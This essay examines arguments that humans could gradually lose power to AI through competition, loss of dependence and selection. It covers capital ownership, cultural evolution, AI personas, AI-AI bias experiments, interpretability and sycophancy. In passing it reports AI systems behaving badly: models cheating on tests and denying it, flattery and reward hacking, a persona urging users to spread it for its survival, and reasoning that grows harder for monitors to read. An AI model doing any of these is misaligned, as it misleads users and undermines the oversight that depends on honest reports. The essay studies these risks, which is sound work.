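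Mowshowitz argues that a person who wants to make money will make more by giving an AI that goal and leaving it alone. An owner who insists on understanding and approving each decision will be slower and lose to one who doesn't. He thinks the paper should have stated a further assumption, that AIs will increasingly act without any owner's practical control because people will choose to set them free. To prevent this, people would have to agree to limit how they use AI, which he expects to be much harder than agreeing to stop developing it.

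Each step in such a handover can be sensible. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) points out that researchers have known since the 1950s that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some fields. He wants people to take advantage of this, but fears that competition between companies and between states could drive the handover further until no human is involved.

On LessWrong, a defender of the paper described the pressure as a contest between two teams of humans and AIs. The humans in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in team B do the same, but add that the humans must stay in charge. Only the stronger team survives. The defender expected team A to win because its AI has fewer constraints, in which case the humans on the winning team would have lost control.

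A critic replied that the extra instruction could leave team B at almost no disadvantage. If its AI is aligned, it can gather resources exactly as team A's AI does and let its humans decide later how to use them. People who study AI risk call this "strategy-stealing". Team B's humans have to give up day-to-day decisions, but they keep the final say over what the resources are for.

The critic also considered what would happen if team B still had work to do on alignment. Suppose its lead over team A is equally likely to be anything between −3 and +3 months. It stops for one month to work on alignment, with a 50% chance of success. To win despite the delay, it needs a lead of more than a month, which has a probability of 2/6. So its chance of winning with an aligned AI is

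2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

compared with a 1/2 chance of winning if it had needed no delay. That is a heavy loss, but team B suffers it only once. If safety instead cost team B 5% of its strength relative to team A in every round, it would be less than half as strong after 14 rounds and about a tenth as strong after 45.

The critic identified this as the main disagreement. The defender expected the costs to continue, because checking whether each new AI is trustworthy would be expensive even if it were perfectly loyal, and careless competitors would skip the checks. This is a good reason to think that nearly solving alignment would not be enough. It gives less support to Mowshowitz's stronger claim, since people who could cheaply confirm that their AIs were loyal could give them a lot of freedom and still own the results.

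### Whether owning capital is enough

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) analyses an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. He finds that labour's share of national income falls towards zero as computing power grows, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Davidson points out that all other income would go to the owners of capital. If those owners are human, humans as a group lose nothing. Even if AIs earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the AIs' running costs, and governments could tax whatever was left.

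To protect people without capital, Davidson suggests that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year.

Beren Millidge doubts that ownership would protect people for long. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, he compares humans to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which industry needed in enormous amounts. Yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, even in countries without a violent revolution.

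One cause was that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories and railways brought much higher returns than farmland, and many of the people who built them had started with very little. Humans might similarly own most of today's capital but little of the capital that is most valuable in an AI economy.

Millidge thinks investors can't, in practice, buy a share of everything to avoid this. Index funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth in a period of upheaval comes from new ones, some of which need little outside money to grow. A commenter replying to Davidson on Kulveit's behalf noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI to advise them.

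Owners also struggle to capture all the value that their capital produces. Landlords could charge farm tenants nearly all the surplus as rent because they knew roughly what a field would yield. They had little idea what a factory on the same land would earn, so industrialists kept much of the gain. Managers usually know more about a company than its shareholders do, and Millidge expects this advantage to be greater when the managers are AIs.

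Small losses of this kind could add up. If humans lose 1% of their wealth to independent AIs in each round of growth, they will own less than half of all wealth after 69 rounds. If they lose half each time, they will own about 3% after five rounds. Millidge concludes that keeping control of a growing economy is "essentially mathematically impossible" unless the existing owners capture all the new value.

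But this calculation assumes that no wealth returns from AIs to people. Suppose a government takes 4% of the AIs' wealth each round and gives it to people. The AIs' share will then rise only to 20%, because at that point 4% of their wealth equals 1% of everyone else's. With a 1% tax, it will level off at half. So people can keep a share of the wealth despite the leak, as long as they can still tax AIs.

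This makes people's position depend on the state, as Kulveit told Davidson. Davidson answered that property already depends on the state. A reply on Kulveit's behalf was that a worker who loses their savings today can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This difference is real, and Davidson's plan for compulsory investment doesn't remove it, because a government that can require people to hold shares can also take those shares away.

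Critics of the comparison with aristocrats have pointed out that many noble families are still rich. A 2019 analysis by Guy Shrubsole, reported in La Vie des idées' *The Oligarchs Charter*, found that less than 1% of England's population still owned more than half its land. But companies, oligarchs and bankers owned as much land as the aristocracy and gentry. Millidge is also talking about relative power. He agrees that the aristocrats' descendants are probably better off than powerful lords were, and thinks most people could similarly become much richer while their share of the economy shrank.

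A more damaging objection, from a commenter on Millidge's post, is that the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were working for themselves. If alignment were solved, aristocrats with 60% of the capital would also have 60% of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to enriching them. Most of Millidge's mechanisms depend on AIs keeping something for themselves, and Davidson sees no reason why competition would push people to let AIs own property. Millidge himself sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AIs, but he expects them to appear eventually through mistakes, hostile humans or a slow drift towards autonomy.

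The difficulty of investing in new companies would not by itself transfer wealth to AIs either, because laws that exclude most humans from private investments exclude AIs too. The likely winners are rich people with good connections. Trammell and Patel (2025) predict much the same result in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argue that in the past, capital became less valuable when there were too few workers to use it, so people who kept accumulating it eventually needed more workers. This raised wages and limited inequality. Full automation would remove that limit. Patel expects that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors could end up controlling the galaxies. In the Forethought interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell discussed how wealth is already becoming more concentrated as investment returns move into private hands.

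Trammell and Patel think a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They also claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the two claims and notes that the wider argument also involves how fast equipment wears out, who really pays a tax and whether countries can coordinate.

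These forecasts support Davidson's view that the danger is power concentration, but they generally take human ownership for granted. Kulveit criticised this habit in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. He argued that economists let the numbers in their models change but assume that society's basic structure stays the same. An economist who commented on the essay largely agreed, and partly blamed journals, whose reviewers dislike unfamiliar models. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about economists' unstated assumptions in *Dos Capital*. The criticism is fair, because a model that assumes humans own everything can't be used to test whether they will keep that ownership, though this doesn't mean they will lose it.

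Even secure ownership would leave most people in a weak position. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a version of which appears in Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, warns that AI could entrench existing powers and give society less reason to care about people. The ownership objection is therefore strongest against the claim that all humans would lose power, and offers little reassurance to people who own almost nothing.

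### The cost of keeping people alive

One objection is that a rich economy could easily afford to keep everyone alive. According to a LessWrong commenter, feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1% of world output, which would fall to 0.01% if output grew a hundredfold and the cost of food stayed the same. A defender of the paper replied that food is a low bar, and that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would take about 100% of today's output. That would still be only 1% of an economy a hundred times larger.

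The defender then compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One pays a person $5,000 and spends the rest on five AIs, each of which can do a person's work. The other runs ten of these AIs. The first company gets the work of six people and the second gets the work of ten, so investors will choose the second. This shows why people would lose their jobs but, as the commenter pointed out, it doesn't show that a society with such companies couldn't afford to feed those people.

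Competition between countries might be a greater problem, because a country that supported its people could fall behind one that put everything into growth. Suppose a country that reinvests all its output grows by 30% a year, and growth falls in proportion to whatever is spent on other things. A country that spends 1% of its output on its people would then grow by 29.7%. After ten years its economy would be about 2% smaller than that of a rival that reinvested everything, and after a century about a fifth smaller. A government might worry about that gap, but the gap would hardly force it to let its citizens starve.

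The costs could be higher during the transition, before output has grown much, or later if land and energy ran short, as Duvenaud fears. Still, the objection seriously weakens the claim that ordinary economic competition would lead to extinction. Even if it's right, people would depend on whoever is in charge, and the commenter didn't think a typical person should find the objection reassuring.

### Asking an AI for advice

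People with wise and loyal AIs could ask them what was likely to happen. A critic on LessWrong argued that anyone who learned that a plan would leave humans powerless would choose a different one, even if they didn't care about humanity. Shareholders, board members and ministers want to keep their own power, and the critic thought this would be enough to keep at least some humans in control.

Kulveit asked who would get this advice, since he doubts that anyone is seriously trying to align AIs to individuals. He also thinks leaders partly serve their institutions, often without realising it. For example, a prime minister may sincerely believe in a policy whose main effect is to preserve the power of the state.

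Like Duvenaud, Kulveit worries that loyal AIs might not be allowed to help. He jokingly imagined an AI that tells its user that humans are gradually losing power and that the government needs massive reform. The AI then says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and other AIs are watching, and offers mental health advice instead. The problem is smaller than the joke suggests in a democracy, where an AI could lawfully help its user campaign or start a party. It would be much worse in a country that had already banned effective opposition.

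People may also not want good advice, because they prefer not to question their religion, upset their colleagues or think about a frightening subject. Another commenter pointed out that an AI could respect all these wishes and still let its user come to a terrible end. An AI that pushed the user to be wiser might do better, but then the AI would be partly in charge. A further commenter answered that people who did listen to good advice would keep their influence. If only 1% of people listened, humanity's influence over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but this loss would happen only once.

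Good advice helps least with problems that nobody can solve alone. A co-author of the paper was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter at the same time. In an arms race, for example, AI diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might compete to make threats they couldn't withdraw.

Davidson is more hopeful because he expects only a few leaders and company heads to matter. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. If necessary, they could sit in bunkers while their AIs competed and then take control of the proceeds. But he also says that one country's AI could trust the other's only after inspecting its code and training data, and neither country would allow this until it had inspected the other's AI.

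One of the paper's authors added that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power before their AI takes over. Anyone who refused might lose ground to those who accepted. The reply about advice therefore works well against the idea that powerful people will lose control without noticing, but less well if they notice and can't agree on what to do.

Mowshowitz also thinks asking an aligned AI for a solution is a reasonable last resort, but he worries that people will do something irreversible first, such as making superintelligent AIs available to everyone.

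### What people control now

The argument also assumes that humans have control to lose. Cowen called the 2025 paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but asked when humans had ever been in control. He pointed out that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit an individual. He thought AIs in China and America were unlikely to collude, so he expected checks and balances to last.

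Mowshowitz replied that the argument doesn't require AIs to collude. Rivalry among AIs might not protect humans, just as rivalry among humans doesn't protect monkeys. He agreed that no single group had ever been in charge, but argued that human preferences had still shaped events because institutions needed human cooperation. When a system failed people badly enough, they could eventually change or replace it.

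A LessWrong commenter made the objection more precise. In the strongest sense, humans have control if whatever they unanimously choose happens. But even in a liberal democracy, a majority of citizens can't reliably make a particular company switch off a data centre, and a supermajority can't do it quickly. Companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold most of the power, so it isn't obvious what AI would change.

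Another commenter thought that a supermajority could usually get its way by passing a law, if it cared enough. Where it couldn't, that would be because other humans had more power, not because humans as a whole had lost it. Both commenters have a point, because people may be unable to close a data centre this month and still be able to ban such data centres over ten years.

Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry about losing that slower kind of control. They define disempowerment as being unable to command resources or influence outcomes, but the definition doesn't specify how many people would have to agree or how long they could take. Without those details, it is hard to tell a new loss of control from the unequal and often slow control that people have now.

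## Whether the newer argument still depends on selection

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control even if no AI seeks power, but their argument still involves selection. They write that those who resist the pressure to replace humans "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Automation spreads by selection because firms differ in how much they automate, they mostly keep their habits from one year to the next, and the more automated ones grow faster. Hendrycks had already written that companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

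Hendrycks also describes ways of losing control that don't require selfish AIs. People may rely on helpful AIs until they can't manage without them, much as many people now struggle to get around their own neighbourhood without a phone map. If AIs also make the world faster and more complicated, people will have to hand over more important decisions to them. Hendrycks notes that these AIs would only be following instructions.

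He also discusses outcomes that nobody intends. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a city can become highly segregated even if all its residents want some diversity. In Hendrycks's example, the leaders of a country at war believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, but that refusing would mean certain defeat. Both they and their enemies may accept the risk.

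Hendrycks also describes a loss of dependence on people. He writes that as people do fewer and fewer tasks, "eventually nothing will really depend on us". He thinks many evolving things, such as political parties, are not a threat partly because they can't exist without people. He suggests building AIs that can't work properly unless humans are doing well. His model is the algae that live inside corals and give them up to 90% of the organic material they make in return for shelter. But he expects evolution to undo any such arrangement eventually, because AIs that didn't need people would be more efficient.

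Hendrycks uses AIs' independence from people to help explain why selection among AIs would turn out badly, while Kulveit and colleagues use competition to help explain why people would stop being necessary.

### What competes with what

Biologists distinguish several levels of selection. Genes can compete within an organism, organisms within a group, and groups with one another. Selection at one level can oppose selection at another, as when a thief does well within a group but a group full of thieves does badly. Hendrycks writes mainly about selection among AI agents, while Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about firms, states and ideas.

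Selection among firms doesn't require any differences among AIs. If every firm rents the same obedient AI, selection among AIs has nothing to act on, but the firms that give the AI more of their work may still grow at the expense of the rest. The reply that people can breed AIs for good behaviour, as they breed dogs, doesn't answer this part of the newer argument, because even a perfectly behaved AI can still take someone's job.

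Selection among firms is slow, however, and most firms will probably automate before a rival drives them out of business. The two parts of the Price equation separate these processes. Suppose people do 90% of the work in half of an industry's firms and 30% in the other half, and all the firms are the same size. The average is 60%. Over the next year the more automated firms grow by 20% and the others don't grow at all. If no firm changes its methods, people's share of the work becomes

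(1.0 × 90% + 1.2 × 30%) / 2.2 = 57.3%

Selection among firms has reduced people's share of the work by 2.7 points. If every firm also shifts another 10 points of its work to AI during the year, people's share falls to 47.3%. Those 10 points are the transmission part of the equation, because they come from changes within firms. Selection accounts for about a fifth of the total change in this example.

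Fear of rivals may cause much of the change within firms, so competition can matter a great deal even if few firms fail. But Kulveit and colleagues also list motives that have little to do with rivals. A government might automate its offices because AIs apply rules more consistently and cost less. It might also prefer AI officials because, if it can control them, they won't take bribes, build a following or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Individuals might turn to AI companions because few humans can offer limitless patience and affection. Once enough people use AI to talk, learn and entertain themselves, anyone who doesn't will find it harder to take part.

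These motives could lead to widespread replacement without selection among firms or states. The process would probably be slower, though, and people would find it easier to make exceptions. A town that preferred human teachers could keep them if it faced no competition.

### How ideas evolve

The argument about culture relies much more heavily on selection. Kulveit and colleagues base it on the theory of cultural evolution that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed in the 1980s. In this theory, beliefs, skills and habits are variants that people copy from one another, and some spread faster than others. Unlike genes, these variants can come from friends, teachers or strangers as well as parents, and people can deliberately improve them before passing them on. People also copy selectively, and may favour what seems to work, what most people around them do, or what successful people do.

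An idea can therefore spread because it helps people or just because people find it easy to pick up. A good recipe helps the cooks who share it. The followers of an ideology may recruit others even though it ruins their own lives. Kulveit and colleagues compare the first kind of idea to mutualists in biology and the second to parasites.

Kulveit and colleagues see a limit on harmful ideas, and that limit comes from selection. Suppose that in each generation ten believers convert three more people, but the belief kills four of the thirteen before they can pass it on. Nine remain, so the belief slowly dies out even though people find it attractive. If AIs could hold the belief and pass it on just as well, those deaths would no longer stop it from spreading. Ten carriers would become thirteen after one generation and about 138 after ten.

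A similar process works on whole communities. A belief may benefit each person who adopts it but weaken the community, which then loses out to others. Hendrycks uses Nazism as an example of an idea that spread at the expense of the people who held it, since it drove Germany to start a war in which millions of Germans died. The example also fits Kulveit and colleagues' account of the limit on harmful ideas, because Germany lost that war, though only after tens of millions of deaths.

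The newer argument's account of culture therefore depends on selection, because selection explains why ideas have had to be at least tolerable for people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to change what selection favours, giving an advantage to ideas that AIs can easily understand and transmit. AIs could also produce and test new variants much faster than people can, leaving societies less time to learn to recognise harmful ones. People can still steer culture through schools, criticism and rules about what platforms may publish, so the outcome doesn't depend on selection alone.

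Selection between communities would also weaken if the world came to share one culture, with or without AI. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, has almost the opposite worry to Hendrycks's, that harmful habits will build up because too little selection remains to remove them.

### Competition without dependence, and dependence without competition

Outside culture, the newer argument seems to combine two mechanisms: competition pushes institutions to replace people, and people are harmed because institutions no longer depend on them. We can test whether the argument needs both by imagining each without the other. The table compares a world of rival firms and states with one under a single government that suppresses economic and military competition. Neither paper works through the cases with a world government, so those entries are inferences from what each paper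 says about competition and dependence.

| | Hendrycks | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals, people still needed | Selfish AI agents begin to spread, but AIs still gain by cooperating with people | Firms and states begin to replace people but still broadly serve them |
| Rivals, people no longer needed | Selfish AI agents displace people and control the future | Institutions stop serving people, who eventually lose control |
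| World government, people still needed | Selection is weak, so it does little to make AIs selfish | The government has to keep people working and cooperating |
| World government, people no longer needed | Selection stays weak for as long as the government can suppress competition | The government has little need to serve people, so they may still lose control |

The papers differ most in the last case. Hendrycks thinks that unprecedented coordination could "thwart natural selection", and he urges companies and countries to attempt it. He would still have reasons to worry about a world government, because he warns that a repressive regime could use AI to watch the public and make its values almost impossible to change. That danger comes from the rulers' intentions, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that even a government without such intentions could stop serving its people.

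The gradual disempowerment argument is weaker than it first appears when a government has no rivals, because losing a reason to look after people doesn't give the government a reason to neglect them. Something else has to push it away from their interests. When governments do have rivals, competition provides that push by putting those that spend resources on people who contribute nothing at a disadvantage.

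Chance could have the same effect as competition. Suppose the government spends 10% of output on its people, and each new budget raises or lowers that figure by one percentage point with equal probability. On average, the figure will stay the same. But if people who receive nothing cannot win anything back, spending will stay at zero once it gets there. The probability of reaching zero is about 3% within 20 budgets and 32% within 100. Biologists call this kind of random change drift, to distinguish it from selection. When the government needed its people, deep cuts would have reduced its revenue and given it a reason to reverse them.

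If competition makes the chance of a cut 60% and the chance of an increase 40%, the chance of reaching zero within 100 budgets rises to about nine in ten. So loss of dependence can lead to disaster without selection, but more slowly and less reliably. Disaster also requires that people can't recover what they lose. A constitution that guaranteed a minimum income might prevent it, if the government continued to obey the constitution.

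A world government wouldn't end selection at every level, either. Hendrycks notes that departments within a large organisation tend to protect themselves and make the rest of it depend on them. If AIs ran the departments, those that won larger budgets might spread at the expense of the others. Ideas would also still compete for attention. The government would have to control far more than war and trade to remove selection completely.

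### Competition between states

Where people are still needed, competition may be part of what protects them now. A state needs healthy and educated citizens largely because they make it stronger than its rivals. Duvenaud made a similar claim, that Western states treated people well because freedom was the best way to achieve growth. A world government that needed workers would have to feed them, but it could keep them ignorant without being overtaken by a rival.

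On this view, competition helps people only while they are useful, and then harms them. Kulveit and colleagues cite two works on the strength of this effect. *On technological determinism* (2015), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, argues that economic and military competition limits what societies can do on a large scale, although anyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while. *Anarchy as architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues, argues that such competition strongly influences how far states support human flourishing, because "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A technology that seems beneficial could therefore leave people worse off if it gives an advantage to more unequal kinds of state.

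AI might be such a technology. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that give up some of its economic benefits to keep their citizens in control may fall behind those that don't. The most powerful economies would then belong to the states in which people have the least influence, even if no citizen anywhere preferred that kind of state.

If Dafoe and MacInnes et al. are right, the newer argument relies on selection in its forecast and in part of its explanation of the past. On their account, institutions have served people partly because the ones that didn't tended to lose. But competition between states leaves them a lot of freedom. Democracies, monarchies and dictatorships exist side by side, and few states have lost their independence through conquest since 1945. An inefficient state can survive for a long time, during which its citizens may be able to change its course.

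### Competition after alignment

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put competition back at the centre of the newer argument in *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk in San Francisco. Carlsmith thinks many readers of the 2025 paper sense that something would still be frightening even if researchers solved alignment. He thinks the clearest way to express this is that people with good values could still be at a disadvantage when competing with others.

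Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, but the parents' values direct it. AIs will eventually be better than people at almost every kind of labour, so people will lose the competition to do the work. But their values might still direct it, just as the parents' values direct the guard even if the parents would be bad at guarding. The important question for Carlsmith is whether human values would remain competitive when AIs do all the work.

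One danger is that competitors make everyone worse off, as in an arms race in which each country would rather have fewer weapons but can't safely disarm alone. All sides would benefit from an agreement, and better technology might make agreements easier to enforce.

Carlsmith worries more that some values may be a handicap in themselves. Critics of the 2025 paper often rely on strategy-stealing, which would then fail because it assumes that an AI with good aims can compete as hard as any other. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would refuse to do this and might fall behind. The locusts would have no interest in agreeing to slow down, because they value the growth itself.

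More ordinary values could also be a handicap. People who refuse to lie, or who stop to reflect, may lose to people who don't. People who want to protect human bodies may be at a disadvantage because bodies are fragile. Carlsmith doubts that the success of liberal democracies proves that good values win, because the evidence covers only about a century.

The locusts are the least convincing part of the case, since the outcome depends on how wars in space would work. A reader of the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence would be easier than attack, and estimated that ignoring the locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value. The more ordinary handicaps are more convincing, but people might offset them with laws, as when courts help honest firms by punishing fraud.

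Carlsmith's version makes the newer argument much more like Hendrycks's, because agents that value growth for its own sake closely resemble Hendrycks's fitness maximizers. It also gives no reason to expect harm from an unopposed government that no longer needs its citizens, a point that Kulveit and colleagues consider essential. The locust argument is best seen as an explanation of how competition could defeat even people who own loyal AIs, and it can't replace the argument about dependence.

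### Selection among AI characters

Some researchers who worked on the 2025 paper have also studied selection involving AIs themselves, and the paper already contains one example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a volatile and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the resulting text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company.

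Raymond Douglas, the paper's second author, turned this into a general argument in the post *Selection Pressures on LM Personas*. A language model can play many characters, or personas. When users share what a persona has written, the text can end up in training data and change what other users expect from a chatbot. Both effects make the persona more likely to appear again, so personas that people talk about should spread.

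Douglas compares two AI characters. Nova believes that it is conscious, tells users that it wants to survive, and asks them to spread the word. Stella, which Douglas invented, also believes that it is conscious but denies it, and asks users to delete the conversation. Nova has an advantage because hardly anyone would hear of Stella. Nova counts as selfish in Hendrycks's sense of the word even if it has no real wish to survive. Selection can act on characters like these even when there are only a few models, because one model can produce many characters.

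Douglas gives examples but no measurements, so it is hard to tell how strong the pressure is. Developers work against it when they train models to avoid unwanted characters, and companies now usually adjust their products to keep Sydney from reappearing. Even so, Douglas expects the pressure to grow. A later Douglas post listed on LessWrong's *LLM Personas* page, *Persona Parasitology*, continues the biological comparison.

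### Whether AIs prefer text by other AIs

Kulveit also worked on the experiments in *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), which measured a possible selection pressure. The preprint appeared six months before the paper on gradual disempowerment. The experiments tested whether language models favour things that other language models have described, using a method adapted from research on job discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names.

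They collected 109 product adverts from a shopping website and 100 scientific papers. For the adverts, GPT-4 reduced each original to a list of facts, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a new advert from that list without seeing the original. For the papers, the models wrote new abstracts from the full text, roughly as long as the human ones. Eight language models then had to recommend one of two products, or pick one of two papers for a literature review. The human and AI texts in each pair described the same product or paper.

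The team also showed pairs to human research assistants without telling them who had written what. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI's text. For adverts, it uses the results from the writing prompt that included the product's title.

| Text | GPT-4 choosing | Range across the eight models | Research assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts by GPT-3.5 | 62% | 52–79% | 29% |
| Adverts by GPT-4 | 88% | 53–95% | 28% |
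| Abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 50–67% | 46% |
| Abstracts by GPT-4 | 77% | 52–82% | 60% |

The difference is large for adverts. GPT-4 nearly always chose the product that GPT-4 had advertised, while people usually chose the other one. The difference is smaller for abstracts, and it shrinks further when the answers are counted in the same way. The table includes the human assistants' "no preference" answers in their totals, whereas the models' figures leave out unclear answers. Without the undecided answers, people chose GPT-4's abstracts 65% of the time, so the models may simply have recognised better writing. Laurito and colleagues therefore found discrimination for products but called the result for papers inconclusive.

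Some models also tended to choose whichever text came first, as GPT-4 did in about 75% of the product tests. The team therefore showed each pair in both orders, but this tendency still pulls the results towards 50% and may hide part of a model's preference. The human comparison is less secure. It used a small group of assistants who were not real customers, and the team described it as preliminary.

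In July 2025, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a later version, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025). It again found that on average the models favoured items with AI-written descriptions more often than people did. Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds* reports that the published study also covered film summaries.

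If people let AI assistants do their shopping, a preference like this would give AI-written adverts an advantage even if customers liked human ones better. That would be selection by AIs, much as Kulveit and colleagues predicted for culture. It wouldn't necessarily harm human sellers, who could ask an AI to write their adverts. Laurito and colleagues compare the cost of doing so to a tax on taking part in the market. They see a greater danger if the best models are available only to AI-run businesses, because human sellers then couldn't buy access to them. The models tested in the preprint are several generations old, so its results show that such a preference can arise but not how strong it is in today's assistants.

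## Whether competition favours AI traits that harm people

Hendrycks predicts that AIs with harmful traits will spread and displace AIs without them, while the critics who compare AI development to dog breeding expect people to weed such traits out. To support either side, evidence has to link a trait to how widely people copy or use the AIs that have it, not just show that the trait exists.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. That is bad for anyone who relies on them, but if all five cheated equally often, cheating couldn't explain why one had more users than another. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints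 about AI agents, including 328 about flattery and 217 about gaming a measure of success. Some users clearly notice and mind these traits, but the complaints don't show whether those users switched to another model, so they also leave open whether competition favours the traits.

Even a trait that accompanies success may not cause it, and an accidental link can disappear when circumstances change.

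### From readable rules to opaque networks

Hendrycks's historical evidence is at least relevant, because it concerns which systems succeeded. He claims that over the history of AI, the fittest systems have had fewer and fewer safety properties. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched about 200 million moves a second using explicit rules that people could inspect. In the 2010s, AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. It overtook typical human players in two hours, and the same method also mastered Go, but nobody could look up why it preferred a move. According to Hendrycks, AI systems became more capable but harder to inspect at every stage. Programmers first wrote rules, then chose which features of the data a system should use, then let it learn the features, and finally let it do so without human supervision.

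AI systems have become more opaque as they have become more successful. But developers weren't seeking opacity, which was a by-product of learning from data, so the trend will continue only if learning from data keeps producing opaque systems. Hendrycks's list of safety properties is also selective. It includes transparency, separable parts and mathematical guarantees, but omits the ability to follow a plain-language instruction such as "don't touch that folder", which Deep Blue lacked and current models mostly have.

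In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which gives evidence that performance and transparency can rise together. Many researchers had given up on interpreting neurons, the simple units that make up a neural network, one at a time because a single neuron often seemed to do several unrelated jobs. A famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata describes retraining that network with design changes that engineers had since adopted to help deep networks learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same, yet 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Engineers had selected for performance and got transparency as a by-product, the reverse of what Hendrycks describes.

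The evidence from language models is less direct. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. But the tools and definitions changed along with the models, so better methods could account for most of the difference.

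Other teams have reached compatible results by other methods. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output, whereas earlier work mostly examined what makes a neuron fire. In the cases sampled at Anthropic, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description in terms of neurons can be as compact as one in terms of the artificial features that researchers had been training separate networks to extract.

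A network can be too big to read even if its parts are readable. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold, so someone tracing what the largest model did has far more to read. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata also calls the essay a working hypothesis.

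Another kind of transparency is getting worse. Developers monitor current models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out while working. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's case, the loss of transparency clearly came with greater ability, as Hendrycks expects.

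Readable neurons might make up for some of this loss. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviour in a modified model, but that they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for that task. Hendrycks was right about the change from rules to deep learning, and he may be right about written reasoning, but the InceptionV1 result is an exception to his claim that competition for performance makes systems harder to inspect.

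### Flattery

Flattery is the most obvious candidate for a harmful trait that users reward. Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that people would end up training AIs to tell them what they want to hear by rewarding the answers they like. OpenAI did roughly that by accident with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

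OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes, one of which added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

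Users' ratings favoured the flattering version, but the developer then removed it through deliberate selection, as a breeder would. The trials are better evidence than most because they compared people who had the update with people who didn't, though they couldn't separate the effect of flattery from the effects of the other changes. The withdrawal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the flattery was so crude that users mocked it in public. A milder version with the same ratings might have stayed.

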